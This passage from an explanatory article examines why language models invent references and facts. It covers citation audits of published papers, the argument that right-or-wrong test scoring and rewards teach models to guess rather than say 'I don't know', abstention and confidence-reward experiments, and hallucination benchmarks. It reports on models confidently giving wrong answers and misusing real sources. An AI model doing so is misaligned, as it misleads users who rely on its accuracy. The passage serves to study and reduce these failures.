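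The study appeared in March 2026 but tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and two small open models, so its rates are weak evidence about the newest systems. Its comparison of different instructions is more useful, since a model that rarely invents references on broad topics may still do so when a user insists on five papers from the past two years about an obscure question.

### Why more invented references reached print

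The number of invented references in published research rose even as models were getting better at references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Three of their four collections were preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. The fourth was a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, which covers biomedical journals. Topaz and colleagues also published an audit of the biomedical literature in The Lancet in 2026.

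The researchers searched for each title in two large databases of academic work, removed references that were probably not academic, and looked up the remaining unmatched titles in Google Scholar. Even before chatbots, a small share of references had no match because of typing errors or works missing from the databases. The share was stable until late 2022 and then rose, which the researchers attribute to language models. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.4% had none afterwards, they would estimate that 0.4% were hallucinated, without identifying which ones.

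| Collection | Main subjects | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method is indirect, but other evidence supports the explanation. The arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers.

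These figures don't contradict Queen and Zou's. A model's rate is the share of its references that are invented, while the total in print also depends on how many references people take from models and how many inventions they remove:

total in print = references taken from models × share invented × share of inventions nobody removes

The number of invented references in print can rise even as chatbots invent them less often. Suppose that researchers take 100,000 references from chatbots in one year, half of them invented, and remove 90% of the invented ones before publication. That leaves 5,000 in print. Two years later, they take 2 million references, of which 5% are invented, and remove the same share. That leaves 10,000. The total would rise further if researchers checked less because the references had become more reliable.

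In the table, SSRN has by far the highest rate of invented references, but PubMed Central has more than ten times as many in total because it contains so many more references.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that AI search tools and research assistants began to supply references automatically at that time. Economics researchers who repeated their 2023 prompts in spring 2025 found that models with web access still invented citations (*Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs*, Economist Writing Every Day, 2025).

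Not everyone uses the latest model, either. In August 2023, GPT-3.5 was free while GPT-4 cost $20 a month, so users who did not pay got the model that invented 55% of its references. Writing and publishing a paper then adds months of delay. The references audited by Zhao, Wang and colleagues end in August 2025, before the release of the newest models that Queen and Zou tested, so the audit can't show whether the total has fallen since.

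### Who lets them through

The invented references were spread thinly over many papers. Papers with a few unmatched references became much more common, while papers with at least half of their references unmatched became only slightly more common. This suggests that authors accepted mostly sound lists without checking every item. A spot check is least likely to help with such lists.

Senior authors whose arXiv papers contained invented references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than authors on comparable papers, and nearly a third had published none. People new to a field are less likely to notice that a paper in it doesn't exist. The real researchers named in invented references also tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. A familiar name may make a reference more believable, but the audit did not test this on readers.

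Moderators and reviewers caught only some of the invented references. An estimated 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. In 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals, 85% of the unmatched references remained in the published versions. Some may have been real works missing from the databases, which editors had no reason to remove. The high percentages also don't prove that the references were convincing, because the same thing would happen if nobody looked them up.

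Looking up references is also becoming less reliable. When a published paper cites an invented work, Google Scholar may create an entry for it, and such entries have multiplied since 2024. A reader who searches for the title will then find it listed, along with a paper that cites it. Some invented references have therefore become harder to spot, regardless of how well the model writes. These entries may also have lowered the audit's estimate, since the researchers accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it.

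### From missing papers to misused ones

As invented works became less common, other faults made up a larger share of the remaining faulty references. In Walters and Wilder's data, real works with wrong details accounted for about a quarter of GPT-3.5's faulty references and about half of GPT-4's. In the orthopaedic study of ChatGPT-5, more than half of all references had a wrong or missing detail, but only 7% were invented, so invented works accounted for at most one in seven faulty references. The comparison is rough because the studies define faults differently, and the orthopaedic one also counted a missing database number as a fault.

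A wrong DOI can make a real work look invented, because it can lead to a different article or to nothing. This is more confusing than a wrong page number, which does little harm if the reader can still find the article. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that among 141 real references GPT-4o gave on mental health, 36% of the DOIs were wrong, compared with 15% of the author lists.

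Citing a real work for a claim it doesn't support is more serious. Suppose a chatbot states that the imaginary botanist Halina Wierzbnik discovered a species of moss, and cites a real article on the mosses of the Tatra Mountains. The title, authors and DOI are all correct, so a search will confirm that the article exists. Only someone who reads it will discover that it never mentions Wierzbnik.

Systems that search before they write can avoid inventing references but still give false answers that are hard to spot. An article from McGill University describes Consensus, a research tool whose makers guarantee that every paper it cites is real but acknowledge that the AI could misread one.

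Zhao, Wang and colleagues say misused sources are both more common and harder to detect than invented ones. Misused sources are harder to detect because checking them takes more work. But their audit did not show that misuse is more common, since it looked only for titles that did not exist. Measuring misuse would have meant comparing millions of claims with the papers cited for them.

The mix of errors can change even if chatbots don't misuse real references more often. Suppose that of every 100 references an early chatbot gives, 50 are invented and another 10 are real but don't support the claim. A later chatbot invents 2 of every 100 and still misuses 10. Someone who checks only whether each title exists will catch 50 of the first chatbot's 60 faulty references, but only 2 of the second's 12.

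## Why do models still guess after training meant to stop it?

In April 2025 OpenAI released o4-mini, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. By then researchers knew several ways to teach a model to say "I don't know". But on SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short questions about mostly obscure facts, o4-mini declined to answer only 1% and got 75% wrong. OpenAI published these figures in September 2025 in a web article announcing the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Kalai and colleagues, whose theorems explain why base models invent facts, argue there that guessing survives later training because developers judge their models by tests that reward it.

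### When a guess is worth making

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model is asked for someone's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any question scored this way, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is true whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one of them must be right.

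Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only if p is above L/(1 + L).

| Cost of an error (L) | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Expected score for an answer with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
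| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A test can produce the same thresholds without negative marks by giving L/(1 + L) of a point for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, for example, answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

OpenAI's figures for o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini show how much the choice of L matters. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

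| SimpleQA, per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Abstained | 1 | 52 |
| Score if an error costs nothing | 24 | 22 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |

The older model scores two points higher than GPT-5-mini when errors carry no penalty, but 47 points lower when the penalty for an error equals the credit for a right answer (L = 1). The ranking reverses once the penalty exceeds about 0.04 points per error. At L = 1, even GPT-5-mini scores slightly below 0, which is what a program that always abstains would score.

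GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini because it abstained more often. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. They then told both models to make their best guess because errors carried no penalty. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. It answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and gained about six right answers. If its other answers stayed the same, fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right.

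### Ten tests and what they reward

In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four well-known leaderboards (public rankings of models). Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". These nine included graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, repairs to real software and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields.

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some problems, such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer. Models used as graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, which further rewards bluffing.

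Kalai and colleagues think tests designed to measure hallucination have little influence compared with the many that reward guessing. They argue that developers use headline scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods, so a technique that replaces guesses with abstentions appears to make a model worse.

This step in the argument has the least support, because the paper documents no case of a developer rejecting a technique for that reason. OpenAI itself released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. A developer can therefore accept a lower score on one test, though it may be harder to accept lower scores on every test that customers and journalists compare.

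### Telling the model how errors count

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing tests but stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams. Developers would no longer have to choose between a model that scores well on accuracy and one that abstains when uncertain.

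A February 2026 study tested whether a simple technique for reducing hallucination would raise or lower the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The technique uses the idea behind semantic entropy but needs less compute because it compares two answers instead of ten.

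Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
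| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, but it also removed many errors. GPT-5's right answers fell from 49% to 42%, while its error rate, the difference between its first two scores, fell from 44% to 14%. When the questions stated the rule, the check raised every score.

In the third column, where L = 0, the instructions told the models never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with one in which the model chose the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points in that column therefore show that a second attempt helps a little, but they are not evidence about abstaining.

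Stating the rule changed the models' behaviour even without the check. At L = 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At both L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Someone who asks for Halina Wierzbnik's birthday does not add that a wrong date will lose three points. A good score under a stated rule therefore shows that a model can hold back when told to, but is weaker evidence of what it does by default. The right penalty also depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. A test that leaves the rule unstated could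 measure whether a model recognises the difference. The scoring also doesn't account for replies such as "I would guess 1891", which may be more useful than either a plain answer or a refusal.

To follow a rule that sets a confidence threshold for answering, a model has to estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes a test of the comparison alone, in which open models receive a proposed answer, the probability that it is correct and the scoring rule, then choose whether to give the answer or abstain. As the title suggests, a model can abstain more often after reading a rule without applying the rule's threshold.

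### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A test influences training only through the developers who read its results, but in reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the main method for training reasoning models, the score itself changes the model. The model makes several attempts at each of a set of questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody rates the replies, so a persuasive style doesn't raise the score, which removes one weakness of RLHF. But the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, whether a wrong answer or "I don't know".

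Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared this right-or-wrong reward with a three-level one that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They used a common training algorithm that judges each reply against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a model gives eight replies when asked what year a learned society elected Wierzbnik. One happens to give the right year, five give wrong years, and two say "I don't know".

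| Reply | Number of replies | Advantage, right-or-wrong reward | Advantage, three-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right year | 1 | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| Wrong year | 5 | −0.38 | −0.71 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | −0.38 | +0.71 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, the lucky guess makes the model more likely to guess and less likely to abstain. If no reply had been right, all eight would have earned the same reward and the model would have learned nothing from the question, so repeated failure does not undo the effect of an occasional lucky guess. Under the three-level reward, the model becomes more likely to abstain whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the 50% threshold for L = 1.

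### More answers from o3

OpenAI's results for its own reasoning models are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. OpenAI (2025) reported results on PersonQA, its test of publicly available facts about people, in the system card (safety report) for o3 and o4-mini. The last two rows of the table are calculated assuming that both published figures are shares of all questions.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
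|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Score per 100 questions if an error costs 1 point | 31 | 26 | −12 |

The error rate doubled from o1 to the newer o3, but accuracy also rose. For every 100 questions, o3 gave about 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI said this was because o3 "tends to make more claims overall". It expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less, but said that the difference between o1 and o3 needed more research.

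The doubling made headlines, but Willison (2025) doubted that it deserved so much coverage, noting that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test. On SimpleQA the change was much smaller. Errors rose from 44% to 51%, and right answers rose from 47% to 49%. OpenAI has said that it trained these models with large-scale reinforcement learning, but comparing two finished products cannot show which part of their development made o3 answer more.

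### The same models before and after

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested four open Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every training problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

The tests used questions that have no answer. Some were school mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information, and others were questions such as "Where are all aliens located?" The researchers also had o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a condition. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version doesn't give the first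 number in the series, so many answers are possible. A model given ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Refusals fell in all four models on all three sets of questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable school problems before training and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The table shows the effect on the same model.

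| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Declined unanswerable school problems | 8% | 85% |
| Declined unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Declined spoiled competition problems | 2% | 90% |
| Right on ordinary school problems | 90% | 85% |
| Right on harder competition problems (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% |

The smallest model hardly changed at a 10% share and needed about 30% before it declined most of the unanswerable questions. Models also gave fewer right answers as the share grew. At a 50% share, the average accuracy of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%.

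The 99% is less impressive than it looks. All the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so a model that had begun to decline every factual question would have scored the same. Questions about aliens also differ from questions about obscure people, which do have answers. And on an answerable problem, "I don't know" still earned no more than a wrong answer, so the training still rewarded guessing on problems that were merely too hard for the model.

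Wei and colleagues tested something closer to the early chatbots' problem, because their factual questions have answers. They trained models on one collection of questions and tested them on that collection and three others. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B answering closed-book. The abstention rates are calculated from the other two columns.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
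| None beyond Meta's own | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" for questions it had failed | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |

When trained with the right-or-wrong reward, the model never abstained, and it had its highest accuracy and its highest error rate. Later papers, including *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *KARL* (2026), start from this side effect. Compared with the model Meta had released, the model trained with the three-level reward made about three-fifths fewer errors and gave almost as many right answers. The fine-tuned model abstained nearly as often, but more often on the wrong questions. Even after the three-level training, two in five of the model's answers were wrong.

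### How much should "I don't know" earn?

The reward for abstaining determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being right, p, is above (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a with Llama 3.1 8B, this time giving it retrieved documents to read. The last three columns show scores calculated from their results.

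| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | **57.7** | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 56.6 | **37.2** | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 50.5 | 34.7 | **3.1** |

Wei and colleagues concluded that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but they judged the models by a score that subtracts one point for each error (L = 1), which matches that reward. If each error loses three points instead, the most cautious of the three models is the best.

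A fixed reward therefore trains the model on one view of how bad errors are. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that users with a different view generally need the model retrained or a different model. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes several models, each trained with a different penalty. On one problem, the model trained without a penalty answered wrongly 62.5% of the time, and the model trained with a penalty of 1 answered wrongly 4.7% of the time.

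The reasons such models give for abstaining do not reliably show whether they could have answered correctly. *Honesty over Accuracy* analysed 44 abstentions. In 59%, the stated reason was a lack of time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long", and in 23% it was that the problem was too hard. The wording was similar whether the model had avoided an error or given up on a problem that models with lower penalties often solved.

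Small changes in the reward can also have large effects. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Right answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
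|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The threshold formula suggests why Granite stopped answering altogether. A model that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones should answer every question if its overall accuracy is above the threshold and none if it is below. Granite, which got 46.8% of the questions right before training, came close to doing this, and its behaviour changed between thresholds of 37.5% and 50%. Qwen's initial accuracy of 67.5% was above all four thresholds, and it kept answering. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes about its own scoring rule that an incentive does not ensure that a model knows its true chance of being right.

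To teach a model to abstain, reinforcement learning also needs some abstentions to reward. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its replies before training, and never afterwards. Jha and colleagues therefore tried first fine-tuning it on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the problems, but got only 35% right, compared with 46% for the original model.

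### The price of an avoided error

Nearly all these methods lose some right answers, and how many depends on the method, the model and the questions. A change that loses some right answers but avoids some wrong ones improves the score when L is greater than the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers avoided. The table gives this break-even value of L for changes described above, calculated from counts per 100 questions.

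| Change | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-answer check, GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.23 |
| Two-answer check, Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.53 |
| Three-level instead of right-or-wrong reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7 | 42.8 | 0.13 |
| Reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Qwen-3-4B | 19.5 | 22.2 | 0.88 |

None of the changes is worthwhile if there is no penalty for errors. Qwen-3-4B gave up the most right answers for each error avoided, partly because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so each abstention gives up more than it would on an open question about a date. Before training, offering the Qwen model an "I don't know" option had already cut its errors to 27.3%, with 65.4% of its answers right. Compared with that result, training lost slightly more right answers than it avoided wrong ones. However, Jha and colleagues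 tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of training a model to withhold doubtful answers, a developer can train it to say how doubtful they are. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it, analyse its own uncertainty and then state its confidence q as a number between 0 and 1. The reward was

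c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. A right answer given with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer given with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that claims certainty scores 0.2 on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1), while one that states 60% confidence scores 0.36, the highest average possible with that answer. In general, a model that honestly states its probability p of being right scores p² on average, so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. The squared term alone would not ensure this, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

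Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They compared the resulting model with the same model trained on the right-or-wrong reward. Calibration error here refers to the model's stated confidence.

| | Right, same kind of question | Calibration error | Right, six other tests | Calibration error |
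|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate model trained to predict which answers were right did almost as well as the new reward on familiar questions, with an error of 0.07, but less well on the other tests.

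This training does not stop a model from guessing. A random birthday given with an honest confidence of 1/365 still gets a reward slightly above zero, so the reward does not favor leaving the date out. But the stated confidence lets a chatbot's maker choose a threshold afterwards without retraining the model. For instance, the maker could hide answers below 50% confidence in a quiz game and below 90% in a medical service.

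Such thresholds would be reliable only for the kinds of questions where the model's confidence is accurate. On the six other tests, the average gap was still 21 percentage points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. A medical service that hid every answer with confidence below 90% could still show users many answers that were much less likely to be right.

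## How often do current systems invent answers?

Published hallucination rates for the leading models of late 2026 range from 4% to 50%, even on a single test. The rates depend both on the model and on what the testers divide the number of wrong answers by.

### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose a chatbot gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 30.

| What the wrong answers are divided by | Calculation | Rate |
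|---|---|---|
| All questions (the error rate) | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |
| Questions the chatbot answered | 10 ÷ 70 | 14% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 10 ÷ 40 | 25% |

The chatbot gives a false answer to 10% of all questions. Because it declines some questions, 14% of the answers it does give are false. When it doesn't produce the right answer, it gives a false one 25% of the time instead of declining, so this rate measures how readily it guesses.

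Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues called this last rate ultracrepidarianism. It can rise even when a chatbot improves, and it can also be low for a model that knows very little. A model that answered only 13 of the 100 questions, 5 correctly and 8 wrongly, would have a rate of about 8%, even though most of its answers were false.

### Knowing more or abstaining more

The AA-Omniscience test, from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, uses the same kind of rate as the 25% figure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how the test was designed to penalise wrong guesses, because most tests reward guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, the original version had 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, which a language-model agent wrote from academic and industry sources. A model's net score is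 its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and called the new version v1.1. The table combines results from the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, which includes models released in November, with those in its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026). Each model ran at its highest effort setting, which lets it reason longest before answering.

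| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ not right) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Fable's hallucination rate, Opus's share of right answers, and the columns for wrong and missing answers are calculated from rounded figures, so Fable's true hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

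Fable answers the most questions correctly of the four systems and seldom abstains. It gives fewer wrong answers than Opus but has a higher hallucination rate, because that rate covers only the questions a system doesn't answer correctly. For Fable these are just 21 in 100, but it gives a wrong answer to more than half of them. Argon gets far fewer questions right but declines to answer almost all the rest. Fable would score higher than Carbon unless a wrong answer lost nearly three times as many points as a right answer gained. Fable would suit a quiz player better, but someone looking up drug doses might prefer Carbon.

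OpenAI's recent models are more like Fable than like Argon. GPT-6 Astra also had a hallucination rate of 50% in October, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, second to Fable for right answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got 63% of the original questions right and Argon got 50%, but their net scores were almost equal (43 and 42). Argon also got 5 percentage points fewer right than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model.

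These questions are deliberately hard, so the percentages are probably worse than in everyday use. Some of the questions are public, so developers might have trained on them. But across 86 models the scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### What the 4.2% figure means

Voss (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* on 13 November that Carbon hallucinated "4.2% of the time" on this test. This matches the leaderboard's rounded 4% for Carbon at medium effort. The rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions Carbon failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. Voss describes it as the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. If Carbon met that threshold at medium effort, it answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly.

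At high effort, Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% and its error rate about 5%. Anyone quoting a rate for Carbon therefore needs to give both the effort setting and the measure. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored one point higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' general index (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

Voss makes the same mistake with a Stanford report that used AA-Omniscience data, writing that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. An older Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists 22% for a version of that model, but again as a share of only the questions it had not answered correctly. Voss also compares these rates with a 3.3% rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a summarization test. That test measures whether a model stays faithful to a given document, which is a different and usually easier task.

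### A year of AA-Omniscience

When the test appeared on 16 November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, giving about as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Anthropic's models did well by hallucinating less, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well by answering more questions correctly. Shortly afterwards, only four of 40 models were above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). A year later, Fable scored 67 on a version with the easiest questions removed.

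Progress on the hallucination rate alone is harder to measure. Argon's rate was 15% on the original questions and 4% on v1.1, while its share of right answers hardly changed. GPT-6 Astra's rate was almost the same on both (51% and 50%). The new questions alone were apparently enough to cause Argon's drop, so rates from the two versions are not comparable.

Carbon and Argon have the lowest rates on the current leaderboard, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model that small can't have stored many obscure facts, so its low rate mainly means that it often declines to answer.

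### One little-known researcher

In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, gave language models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements in each reply. He collected the replies between April 2025 and February 2026. His abstract mentions 29 models, but his table of results lists 33.

Thirteen models made no false statements, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The others made between one and at least ten, and Grok 4 made nine. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.1 made two false statements, while GPT-5, released three months earlier, made none. Gemini 3 Pro made four, while the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made none.

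Many of the inventions were close to the truth, and a reader who didn't know Monperrus would have no reason to doubt them. Two models gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981, and several dated his 2008 doctorate to 2007 or 2009. Gemini 3 Pro placed his postdoctoral research at McGill University instead of in Darmstadt. Five models invented research groups with plausible abbreviations, such as "Software Improvement Technology" (SWIT).

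The count of false statements isn't adjusted for the length of the reply, so a score of zero doesn't show that a model had much accurate information about his life. The shortest reply, from GPT-5-nano, contained no false statements, and the longest, eight times as long, contained at least ten. Some models wrote that their information had gaps, and GPT-5 added where the reader could check. One Qwen model replied that there was no widely recognised person of that name. Monperrus considers this reply correct but not very helpful, and the model does not appear in his table.

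The test used one person and one reply per model, so the ranking means little, and a second attempt might change it. It does show that some models made no false statements in reply to a request that GPT-4 answered with seven. It doesn't show whether they would do as well with someone who has a single mention online, like the imaginary Halina Wierzbnik. Monperrus is little known to the public, but he has published research and software under a name he believes nobody else shares.

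He also tested whether models could find the known false statements in these biographies when given a list of them. Gemini 3 Pro, which had made four itself, found 88% of the false statements and was right about 99% of those it marked. It checked biographies against a text much more reliably than it wrote them from memory.

### Follow-up questions in law, medicine, research and code

A model can write a biography in one reply, but people often ask several questions in a row. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by further turns of conversation. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A separate program then searched the web, opened the cited documents, including PDFs, and judged whether they supported the claims.

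The lowest hallucination rate across all models and settings tested was about 30%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. Fan and colleagues found that even models with web search often cited material that did not support their claims.

The same model had made no false statements about Monperrus. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because HalluHard can count a true claim with an unsuitable source as a hallucination, while MonperrusBench does not. HalluHard's questions are also harder, and an error in one reply can affect the next. This may have happened when Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real.

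Fan and colleagues published their results in February 2026, and Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.5 with stronger models. The 30% figure is therefore a poor estimate for the newest systems, but it is good evidence that web search had not solved the problem by early 2026.

### What retrieval fixes

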